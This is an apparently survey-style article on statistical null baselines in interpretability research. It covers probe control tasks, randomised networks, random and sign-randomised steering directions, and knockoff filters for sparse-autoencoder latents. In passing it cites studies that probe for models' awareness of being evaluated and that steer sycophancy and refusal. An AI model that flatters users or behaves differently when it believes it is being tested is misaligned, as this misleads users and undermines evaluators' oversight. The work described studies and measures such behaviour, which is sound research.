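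A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control accuracy to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

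Control accuracy also depends on the representation being probed. The same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with activations from an untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second, presumably because word identity is harder to read from later layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

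*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A control task may therefore fail to detect a probe that learns a rule instead of memorising. The non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks probably learned a rule of this kind for the order of the names. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe. This measure penalises probes that need a complicated rule or many examples.

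Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. Some newer studies design the random labels to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than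 a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing).

Control labels can fail to test for memorisation. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned a random answer letter to each question in a visual benchmark. If each question appears only once, no probe can predict the random letters of questions it hasn't seen, however much it can memorise. Its control accuracy will stay near 25%, so its selectivity will only measure how far its accuracy on the real task exceeds chance.

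### Probes on untrained networks

Another long-standing control probes an untrained network using the real labels. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) found that an untrained network did very well on a range of probing tasks. The network received ready-made word vectors, and its random weights also crudely encoded word order. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer.

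That comparison understates the effect of ELMo's training, because the probe's control accuracy was ten points lower on ELMo's second layer. The probe had less access to word identity there, so it must have relied more on something else. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) showed a similar difference by giving the probes less data. With 1% of the training examples, probes on untrained networks did worse than those on any trained model, and worse than guessing each word's most common tag. Probes on untrained networks probably memorise combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples.

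The gap between trained and untrained networks is larger on some tasks. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested randomised versions of two multilingual models on grammatical features of words. The randomised models beat a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer, but fell far short of the trained models. Their accuracy matched that of a probe on their own embedding layer, so the random layers seem to have added nothing.

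### Testing a probe against 100 randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this baseline into a significance test. The researchers trained a probe on each layer of a trained network and recorded its score. They then made 100 randomised copies of the network, trained the same kind of probe on each copy, and used the copies' scores as the null distribution for a Monte Carlo p-value.

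| Property | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer far above guessing | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Above the most frequent answer | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Embeddings about 100 standard deviations above guessing | Final layers about 25 standard deviations better |

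The baseline matters for the coordinates because a probe on the embeddings of place names already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. A gap of 25 standard deviations can still be small in practical terms. The copies with random layers all kept the trained embeddings, so their scores probably varied very little, and even a modest improvement would be many standard deviations.

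BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The probes used activations averaged over each text, which favours methods that amount to counting words, and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. The researchers similarly say that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the tokens.

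With a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers at the 5% level, a researcher would need at least 239 copies before any layer could pass.

To estimate a false discovery rate, researchers could probe for many properties and count how many pass on a randomised copy of the network. Suppose 120 of 300 properties pass an accuracy threshold on the trained network and 60 pass on the copy. If the claim is that training made these properties readable, up to half of the 120 findings may be false. If the claim is only that a probe can read them from the activations, the 60 passes on the copy aren't evidence of error.

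### Concept vectors from random images

Researchers who study image classifiers use a null closer to a null component, because it is a direction that goes through the same pipeline as the real ones. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether a classifier uses concepts such as stripes to recognise zebras. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the *concept activation vector*. Their score is the share of zebra images for which a small step in this direction makes "zebra" more likely. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

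Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues trained the vector many times, typically 500, each time against different random images. They accepted a concept if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried this test on concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks, or colours and aprons. Every result was significant. The classifier might use colour to recognise aprons, but a test that gives a significant result for every pair can't show which concepts the classifier uses.

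Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Adding more runs makes this problem worse. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Reusing the same arbitrary set of images in every run could easily produce a bias of 0.02.

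They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the images and trains a new vector each time. They also tried random vectors as the null. With their own scoring method and before any correction, 93% of the shark tests were significant with the t-test, 40% with random vectors and 13% with shuffled labels. These percentages are consistent with only 15 tests, so they are rough. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the tests with shuffled labels was significant. Random vectors were apparently too easy to beat, perhaps because even a vector trained on shuffled labels picks up some of the structure of the real activations.

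Later work also builds the null from concept vectors. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains vectors to separate one random set of images from another, and requires a concept's average score to differ from the average score of these random vectors at p < 0.01. The scores still depend on which random images the researchers draw, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives rules for how many to use.

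### How well does a random direction separate two classes?

A random direction involves no training. Researchers project the activations onto it and measure how well the projections separate the two classes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions as a baseline for trained directions meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The random directions had an AUROC close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the trained directions reached 0.7 or more.

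The spread of AUROCs across random directions shows how well those directions separate the classes, and it was narrow in this study. The average is 0.5 even if every direction separates the classes well, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a direction is as likely to be drawn as its reverse.

One would expect a narrow spread in a large activation space, even if the classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose two classes have averages ten standard deviations apart in a space of 2,304 dimensions, with equal variation in every direction. The best direction separates them almost perfectly. A random direction typically captures only 1/48 of the gap (1/√2304), or about 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction can do better if the classes differ along the directions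 that vary most. Beating random directions therefore shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the chosen direction represents the intended concept. A direction for text length or formality might beat them too.

The best of many random directions is a much tougher comparison. With 50 examples per class and labels unrelated to the activations, the AUROC of a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.058, and the best of 10,000 such directions would typically reach about 0.72. The best would reach about 0.95 with ten examples per class and about 0.57 with 500. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, some direction will almost always separate any labelling of them perfectly. Testing the chosen direction on fresh examples removes the advantage it gained from being selected.

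Picking the best layer causes a milder version of the same problem. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on shuffled labels and got an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. The real probes still scored higher, between 0.71 and 0.77, but a researcher who reports the best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels.

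*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested a random baseline for probes of evaluation awareness. Some studies build these probes by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another, and report how far the best layer's AUROC is from 0.5. Noël kept one study's prompts and procedure but randomly chose which prompt in each pair went into which set, so the resulting direction had no consistent meaning. Such directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four models, each tested with two prompt formats. The examples used for scoring were also easy to separate by wording alone, since a classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993.

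A different kind of control projects activations onto many random directions at once. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it alongside shuffled labels and word features, but notes that the projection keeps part of the original information, so it isn't a chance baseline.

### Directions that detect a behaviour but don't suppress it

A null for a probe cannot show whether the network uses what the probe reads. A *necessity check* removes the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the behaviour stops. In 2026, researchers applied this check to refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in open-weight chat models. Removing the direction reliably suppressed the behaviour in only four of eight combinations of model, behaviour and fitting method. In one model, removing a refusal direction made refusals three percentage points more common.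 That direction was the difference between two average activations, so it could also contain other differences between the prompts, such as length or formality. Removing a version corrected for the largest source of variation within each class reduced refusals by 17 percentage points.

If deleting a probe's direction doesn't change the network's behavior, that doesn't prove the network ignores the information, either. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained networks on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained, and it was as accurate as the original. This can happen because the activations hold the same value in two places, so deleting one copy leaves the other for the network to use.

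Jiang then deleted directions one at a time, retraining the probe after each deletion, until the probe did no better than guessing or the budget ran out. On the odd-or-even task, this removed 71% and 89% of two pretrained models' accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The results varied widely between training runs. The deletion was also often incomplete, so these figures may understate the effect of removing all the information.

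The random comparison is essential when researchers delete most of the available directions. On a task of counting nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 removed between 31% and 64% of small networks' above-chance accuracy.

Even a complete deletion can leave the behaviour intact. In one run of a small network on the odd-or-even task, Jiang deleted 23 directions, and a new linear probe then barely beat guessing. The network still solved the task as well as before, so it either stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read or didn't need it at that layer.

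## What does a random-direction control show about steering?

Steering studies usually rely on the same null as Jiang's deletion experiments, a random direction, and most steering vectors beat it easily.

### How researchers build and test a steering vector

The most common method is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA). To build a vector against sycophancy, researchers write pairs of texts that differ only in the model's answer, which contradicts a mistaken user in one text and agrees in the other. They run both texts through the model and subtract the activations at a chosen layer. For pair i, the difference is

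d_i = h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)

where h is the activation vector at the last token. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, usually rescaled to a length of 1. Averaging keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels much of the rest. While the model writes, the researchers add c × v to its activations at that layer, where c sets the strength.

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will change what the model writes. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length, drawn so that every direction is equally likely (an *isotropic* direction). If only the steering vector changes the behaviour, its length alone can't explain the change.

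*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this control to a direction that makes a model decline to answer. It describes random directions as suitable because they are nearly perpendicular to the tested one, with cosine similarities of 0 ± 0.02. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) relies on the same property in a 2,048-dimensional space. However, being nearly perpendicular to the tested direction also makes random directions a weak control.

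### Why random directions are easy to beat

In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction's cosine with the steering vector has a standard deviation of 0.022, so researchers would have to draw about 300,000 random vectors, on average, to get one with a cosine above 0.1. As with probes, outperforming these random vectors doesn't show that the steering vector represents the intended concept.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested more demanding alternatives. It used *function vectors*, which researchers build by averaging attention-head outputs over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense. An effect of 1 means the vector helped as much as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every later layer.

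A random-direction control can make a steering effect look specific to a task when it isn't. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector of equal length, but three other vectors of that length had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. Two of them came from the same task, so only the third was surprising, because it was the function vector for a different task. The task's own vector also beat the random control in a Llama model, but there the effect was specific to the task, reaching 0.82 while no alternative exceeded 0.09. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, which they had chosen because steering worked well there.

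A vector can also beat random directions for a reason unrelated to its label. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". After they subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length, a shift of 4.63 towards the intended answer remained. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With A as "normal", B as "expected" and C as "taboo", the vectors still pushed towards the original letters by 3.07, but away from the intended meaning by 0.97. The letters had more influence than the meanings under all five reassignments. On another dataset, about judgements of everyday actions, the meanings had more influence.

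A random direction is a null only if the intervention's information is carried by its direction. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely worked with ordinary steering, which uses a fixed strength. When the strength varied with the context, random directions and even single neurons rivalled learned directions on six of 11 tasks. The varying strength presumably supplied the information the direction lacked, much as a learned encoder helped the partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

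### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Two vectors of equal length can affect a model by very different amounts, because models seem to be more sensitive along the directions in which their activations vary most. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that isotropic random directions changed the model's predictions less than random directions of the same length that had the same covariance as real activations.

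Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction disturbed GPT-2 much more than an isotropic random change of the same size, and had called the autoencoder's errors pathological. When Lee and Heimersheim used the covariance-matched null instead, most of the excess disturbance disappeared at the layer they studied most closely, though the result varied between layers.

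Researchers can instead match vectors by how much they disturb the model on unrelated text. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if steering leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, define the disturbance κ as the average over neutral prompts x:

κ = average of KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_cv(·|x))

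Here p gives the original model's probabilities and p_cv those of the steered model. For a small push,

κ ≈ ½c² × vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the activations. The same push changes a behaviour score s by about c × vᵀ∇s, where ∇s is the direction that raises the score fastest. Solving the equation for κ to get c, and substituting, gives

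Δs ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀ∇s/√(vᵀFv)

Once κ is fixed, the vectors differ only in how much of their disturbance goes into the behaviour. If researchers fix the length instead, vᵀFv can differ between vectors. If a random direction has a quarter of the steering vector's vᵀFv at the same length, it produces a quarter of the divergence. Doubling its length makes the divergences match and roughly doubles its effect on the behaviour. A control of equal length can therefore make random directions look weaker than they are.

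KL matching also has limits. Two vectors that change the model's outputs equally on the neutral prompts may not do so on other text, and the formula becomes inaccurate for large steering vectors.

### The SteerCheck audit

Luo and colleagues tested one anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B against 960 null vectors. They adjusted each vector's strength until its divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour scores. The nulls came from three families of 320:

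- *Isotropic* directions are random in the whole activation space.
- *Principal-subspace* directions are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- *Sign-randomised* directions come from the same pairs as the steering vector, but a coin flip for each pair decides whether to reverse its difference before averaging.

Sign randomisation is the steering equivalent of shuffling a probe's labels. It keeps the texts, the layer and the averaging the same, and should remove only the consistent difference between sycophantic and other answers.

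The steering vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 questions. The table compares this increase with the results for the nulls.

| Null family | Nulls with at least this effect | Adjusted p-value | 95th percentile of null effects | Standard deviation of cosine with tested vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 2.35 | 0.014 |
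| Principal subspace | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 3.84 | 0.338 |
| Sign-randomised | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | 4.12 | 0.577 |

The unadjusted p-values against the isotropic, principal-subspace and sign-randomised nulls are 1/321, 1/321 and 5/321. The Holm correction for three tests multiplies the smallest by three, raises the next to match it, and leaves the largest unchanged, which gives 3/321, 3/321 and 5/321. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the vector beat the first two nulls but not the sign-randomised ones.

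The vector also had to help on nearly every question. Luo and colleagues measured this by the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes, which was −1.5. The vector failed this part of the test against all three families, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97, so it failed the test overall. Luo and colleagues had not checked how well this part could detect a good vector, so the failure is weak evidence against this one.

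The nulls' effects depended strongly on their cosine with the steering vector, with a rank correlation of 0.94 within the sign-randomised family. Across all three families, even nulls with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the steering vector's effect on average, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Other differences between the families may have contributed to these averages.

The estimated false discovery rate would therefore depend heavily on the choice of family. A pipeline that accepted every vector with an effect above 2.35 would accept 5% of the isotropic nulls. It would accept roughly 40% of the sign-randomised nulls, because their cosines were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1 and a cosine of about 0.15 was typically enough to exceed 2.35. For a steering vector with an empty label, 5% is probably too low, because such a vector would still be an average of real activation differences. The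 40% figure is probably too high, because many of the sign-randomised nulls contain the concept under test.

### Why sign-randomised directions resemble the tested vector

The cosines follow from a short calculation. Let u be the steering vector's direction, with length 1, and let p_i = d_i · u be the part of each pair's difference that lies along it. After the coin flips, the part of the new average along u is

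(1/n) × Σ ε_i p_i

where n is the number of pairs and each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of rms(p_i)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. By the same reasoning, the typical length of the whole new average is rms(‖d_i‖)/√n. The cosine is the part along u divided by the length, so √n cancels:

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(d_i · u)/rms(‖d_i‖)

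The nulls' similarity to the steering vector therefore depends on how much the pairs agree, and adding more pairs doesn't reduce it. In the SteerCheck audit, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. About 37% (A²) of the squared length of the differences lay along the steering vector. If the 128 differences had pointed in unrelated directions, A would have been about 0.09.

Rescaling the nulls can hide strong agreement between pairs. If every pair had exactly the same difference, each null would be a shorter copy of the steering vector or of its reverse. With 128 pairs, the coin flips would shrink the average to about 9% of its original length, which would show that the real pairs agreed far more than chance predicts. Matching the nulls by length or by divergence discards that evidence. After rescaling, about half the nulls would be identical to the steering vector, so its p-value could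 hardly fall below 0.5.

Luo and colleagues call this similarity *alignment leakage*. They found it in all 21 combinations of layer and training pairs they examined, across two Qwen models, with standard deviations of the cosine between 0.44 and 0.92. The four nulls that worked slightly better than the anti-sycophancy vector were so similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, that their results are hardly a sign that the vector is spurious.

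Leakage limits what the comparison can detect, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the p-value. The p-value's validity depends on a separate assumption, that each pair's difference would be equally likely to point either way if the vector had no real effect. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the nulls' cosines, which researchers can compute from stored activations without running the model again.

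The sign-randomised nulls may contain the most signal for the steering vectors that work best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model and found that steering was more reliable when the pairs' differences pointed in more similar directions. This agreement also raises A and makes the nulls harder to beat.

### Could a good vector have passed?

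Luo and colleagues checked their test by building artificial vectors with a known cosine to ∇s, the direction that raises the behaviour score fastest. Only those with a cosine of 0.20 reliably exceeded the 95th percentile of all three null families. The real vector had a cosine of 0.154, and artificial vectors at 0.15 failed. The full set of comparisons had little power to detect a vector this weakly aligned with ∇s, so the real vector's failure against the sign-randomised nulls doesn't show that it lacked a specific effect.

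The positive controls used 512 test items and 999 nulls per family. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed both parts of the test against every family in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic, included as a harder case, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

These passes are less reassuring than they look, because the French vector was probably compared with easier nulls than the anti-sycophancy vector was. In the positive controls, Luo and colleagues reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16 instead of flipping a coin for each pair. Whatever all the pairs share then cancels completely, so these nulls should resemble the steering vector less than coin-flip nulls would. Such nulls also can't include the real arrangement, in which no pairs are reversed, and this weakens the usual justification for treating the vector's rank among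 them as a p-value.

None of the three passes survived a sensitivity analysis at Γ = 1.10. Γ is conventionally the maximum odds that a pair points in either direction, so a value of 1.10 allows probabilities between about 48% and 52%. A small bias in how the pairs were written could therefore overturn the results.

A further experiment by Luo and colleagues showed a problem that a random-direction control could not have revealed. They gave two models 64 facts, each with one user who had the fact wrong and another who had it right, and scored the answers in two ways. Steering raised the score for the mistaken user in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but in three of them it lowered the score for the user who was right. That pattern fits a vector for contradicting the user better than one for telling the truth. Both kinds of vector would beat a random direction, which is unlikely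 to do either consistently.

### Why the nulls can average zero and still have a long tail

A larger study, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), seems to contradict the SteerCheck result. It tested CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. The vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 on new questions. Raj compared each combination with 20 nulls from each of three families. One family, the label-shuffled nulls, is the same as SteerCheck's sign-randomised directions, but matched by length.

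| Null family | Average effect of the nulls | Settings where the vector exceeded the nulls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Isotropic, equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 (72%) |

Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions. The very large difference in averages is poor evidence for this, because the nulls would average close to zero even if many of them resembled the steering vector.

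Random steering vectors have an average effect of zero because a null vector and its reverse are equally likely, and their opposite effects cancel. The same symmetry keeps the average AUROC of random directions at 0.5. Even if every null had an effect as large as the steering vector's, half would act in the opposite direction and the average would still be zero. Researchers therefore need to compare the steering vector's effect with the tail of the null distribution as well as its mean.

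In Raj's study, the label-shuffled and isotropic nulls have different tails. The steering vectors failed to beat the label-shuffled nulls in 30 settings, but failed to beat isotropic nulls of equal length in only four. Yao and colleagues found a milder version of this in CRISPRi screens, where two kinds of control guide had similar averages but different variances. The isotropic nulls also became harder to beat when Raj matched them by KL divergence instead of length, as the matching formula predicts if equal length gives random directions too small a dose.

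These counts are rough. With 20 nulls, a vector must beat at least 19 of them to exceed the 97.5th percentile, and a vector no better than its nulls would do that between 5% and 10% of the time. The 109 settings come from only 28 combinations of model and behaviour, so they are far from independent. In one model, Raj could match the divergence for only 82% of the random directions.

Symmetry doesn't explain everything, because SteerCheck's isotropic nulls raised the score by an average of 1.12. That is more than a quarter of the steering vector's effect, although the nulls had tiny cosines with that vector. Effects that reverse when the vector is reversed would have cancelled out, so the shift must come from an effect that random vectors have whichever way they point. Perhaps almost any disturbance weakens the model's tendency to agree with the user.

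Raj's averages could hide a shift like that because they combine settings meant to strengthen a behaviour with settings meant to weaken it, and movement in the intended direction counts as a gain in both. If every random push made a model less sycophantic, the shift would count as a gain in the settings meant to weaken sycophancy and as a loss in the others. Reporting the two kinds of setting separately would reveal the shift.

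### When the random direction changes the behaviour

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, give an example of a random direction with an effect of its own. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, using a direction from a probe that predicted whether the next event would be a "social event", one that changes the relations between characters. Their control was a single random direction of the same length, made exactly perpendicular to the probe's direction. For each condition and strength, the model wrote 100 stories from the same random seeds, and another language model labelled the events.

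The table shows the change in the share of social events, in percentage points, compared with no steering.

| Strength | Steering towards social events | Steering away from them | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At strengths 16 and 32, the 95% intervals for the random direction's effect exclude zero. Jung and colleagues still found that steering moved the share in both intended directions compared with either no steering or the random direction, so the main result holds at those strengths.

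At strength 8, whether the vector appears to work depends on the baseline. It increased the share by 3.6 points compared with no steering, which was not significant (p = 0.15), but by 6.7 points compared with the random direction (p = 0.006). Nearly half of the 6.7 points came from the random direction lowering the share. When steering away from social events, the random control makes the effect look smaller. At strength 16, the reduction is 24.4 points compared with no steering and 17.8 points compared with the random direction.

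The right baseline depends on why the random direction lowered the share. If any push of that size lowers it, the steering vector does too, and subtracting the random direction's effect removes this side effect. If this particular direction happened to steer the model away from social events, subtracting its effect introduces an error. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from one random direction. With a few dozen, they could use the average to estimate the shared side effect and the spread to estimate how much individual directions differ.

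The steering vector and its reverse provide another estimate. At strength 16, their effects were +17.1 and −24.4 points. Half the difference between them, 20.7 points, is the part that reverses with the vector. Their average, −3.6 points, is the part that doesn't, and it is only about half as large as the random direction's effect. This calculation is less reliable at strength 32, where steering away from social events left so few of them that the share could hardly fall further.

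A null that changes the output can still help estimate a false discovery rate if it goes through the same test as the real candidates. If a pipeline accepts any direction that significantly changes the share of social events, this random direction passes at strengths 16 and 32 and should count as an accepted null. Jung and colleagues used a stricter test, which required a direction to raise the share when added and lower it when subtracted. They steered both ways with the probe's direction but only one way with the random direction, so we can't tell from their data whether the random direction would have passed.

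## Has the false discovery rate of features or circuits been controlled in practice?

Researchers have mostly used random directions, shuffled labels and random networks to judge one vector, one probe or one average score at a time. Few have tried to control the false discovery rate of a whole list of components, which is harder. The most direct attempt for SAE latents is Enkhbayar's, which uses a statistical method called the knockoff filter.

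### How the knockoff filter works

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a variable that keeps its correlations with the other variables but adds no information about the outcome. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that Enkhbayar used. It works for any relationship between the variables and the outcome, and it doesn't need p-values.

In the knockoff filter, a variable is null if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. Suppose a latent for exclamation marks often fires in the same sentences as a latent for praise. It will correlate with favourable reviews, but it is null if it adds no information beyond the praise latent. A knockoff keeps this overlap with praise, but shuffling the latent's values would destroy it, so a shuffled copy would correlate less with favourable reviews than the null latent does.

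Researchers generate the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. Swapping any variable with its own knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged, which is called the *exchange property*. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) explains that, as a result, even someone who had seen the outcome and all the other data couldn't tell a null variable from its knockoff.

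If the variables are jointly normal (Gaussian), researchers only need to match means and covariances. Each knockoff has the same covariance with every other variable as its original does. Its covariance with the original can be lower than the original's variance, which helps the filter tell the two apart. But when variables are highly correlated, only a small reduction is possible, so the knockoffs are nearly identical to the originals and the filter loses power.

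Next, the researchers fit one model to the originals and knockoffs together, and record a score for each, such as the size of its regression coefficient. If Z_j is the score of variable j and Z̃_j is the score of its knockoff, the test statistic is

W_j = Z_j − Z̃_j

A large positive W is evidence that the variable matters. Swapping a variable with its knockoff exchanges Z and Z̃, which reverses the sign of W. If the variable is null, the swap leaves the distribution of the data, including the outcome, unchanged, so W and −W have the same distribution and W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the W values, the signs of the null ones behave like independent coin flips.

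About as many null variables should therefore have W above a threshold t as below −t. The filter treats everything below −t as an estimate of the false findings above t, much as target-decoy competition uses decoys. For a target rate q, it takes the lowest t at which

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and accepts every variable with W ≥ t. Suppose that the target is 20%. At t = 0.5, nine variables are above the threshold and one is below its negative, so the ratio is 2/9, or 22%, which is too high. At t = 0.4 the counts are 11 and one, for a ratio of 18%. At t = 0.3 they are 13 and three, for 31%. If no lower threshold works either, the filter accepts the 11 variables above 0.4.

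The added 1, which the exact guarantee requires, also sets a minimum length for the list. Even if no variable falls below −t, the ratio for a list of k variables is 1/k. If the filter accepts any variables, it must therefore accept at least 10 at a target of 10% and at least 20 at a target of 5%.

### 129 latents for the sentiment of film reviews

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences through Pythia-70M and kept the 512 of 32,768 latents at one layer that had the highest average activity. He built a Gaussian knockoff of each and fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether a sentence was favourable from all 1,024 latents and knockoffs. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 latents passed the threshold of 0.158.

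Barring ties, the threshold rule implies that exactly 11 latents had W at or below −0.158. With 129 findings, 11 is the most that keeps the ratio within 10%, because the ratio adds one to the count, and 12/129 is 9.3% while 13/129 is 10.1%. If there had been only ten, the filter could have lowered its threshold to include one more negative value and still met the target.

The guarantee limits the false share to 10% only on average over repetitions of the study, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 findings are false. If all 11 latents below −0.158 are null, the list could easily contain between about 4 and 23 null latents by chance, which would make roughly 3% to 18% of it false, even with perfect knockoffs.

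Choosing the 512 latents by activity didn't bias the filter, because the choice ignored the sentiment labels. But it does limit the claim, because the filter only tests whether each latent adds information to the other 511. A latent can therefore pass just because it is a proxy for one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out.

### Gaussian copies of latents that are usually zero

The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the variables, and *ARK* (2023) describes this requirement as a key assumption of the method. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that a Gaussian is used in place of the true distribution, but later claims that the paper's guarantee doesn't assume normality.

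The latents are far from Gaussian, since their activations are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of inputs. Its Gaussian knockoff would often be negative and practically never zero, so the two would be easy to tell apart, and the exchange property fails.

Barber and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from an imperfect distribution:

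FDR ≤ q × e^ε + the probability that some null variable's discrepancy exceeds ε

The discrepancy measures how far a variable and its knockoff are from being exchangeable, and it adds up over examples. A total of 0.1 would raise a 10% limit on the false discovery rate to about 11%. Over 4,096 sentences, that allows an average of about 0.00002 per sentence. The theorem also assumes that the true and assumed distributions allow the same values, but a Gaussian gives exact zeros no probability, so the theorem provides no useful limit for these knockoffs.

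The actual false discovery rate may still have been close to 10%. Barber and colleagues' limit describes the worst case, and a regression depends heavily on averages and covariances, which Gaussian knockoffs match. However, Barber and colleagues also cite examples in which matching only these quantities failed to control the rate because the variables had heavy tails. Latents that are usually zero and occasionally large may have the same problem.

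Researchers could test this by keeping the real activations and generating artificial labels from a few chosen latents. They would then know which latents affect the labels and could count the filter's mistakes. They could also build better knockoffs with deep generative models, which Barber and colleagues mention as a way to learn a distribution from unlabelled data. A language model can supply activations for as much unlabelled text as researchers want.

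### What about the other 383 latents?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The filter can't support the claim about the other 75%, because it limits false findings but not missed ones.

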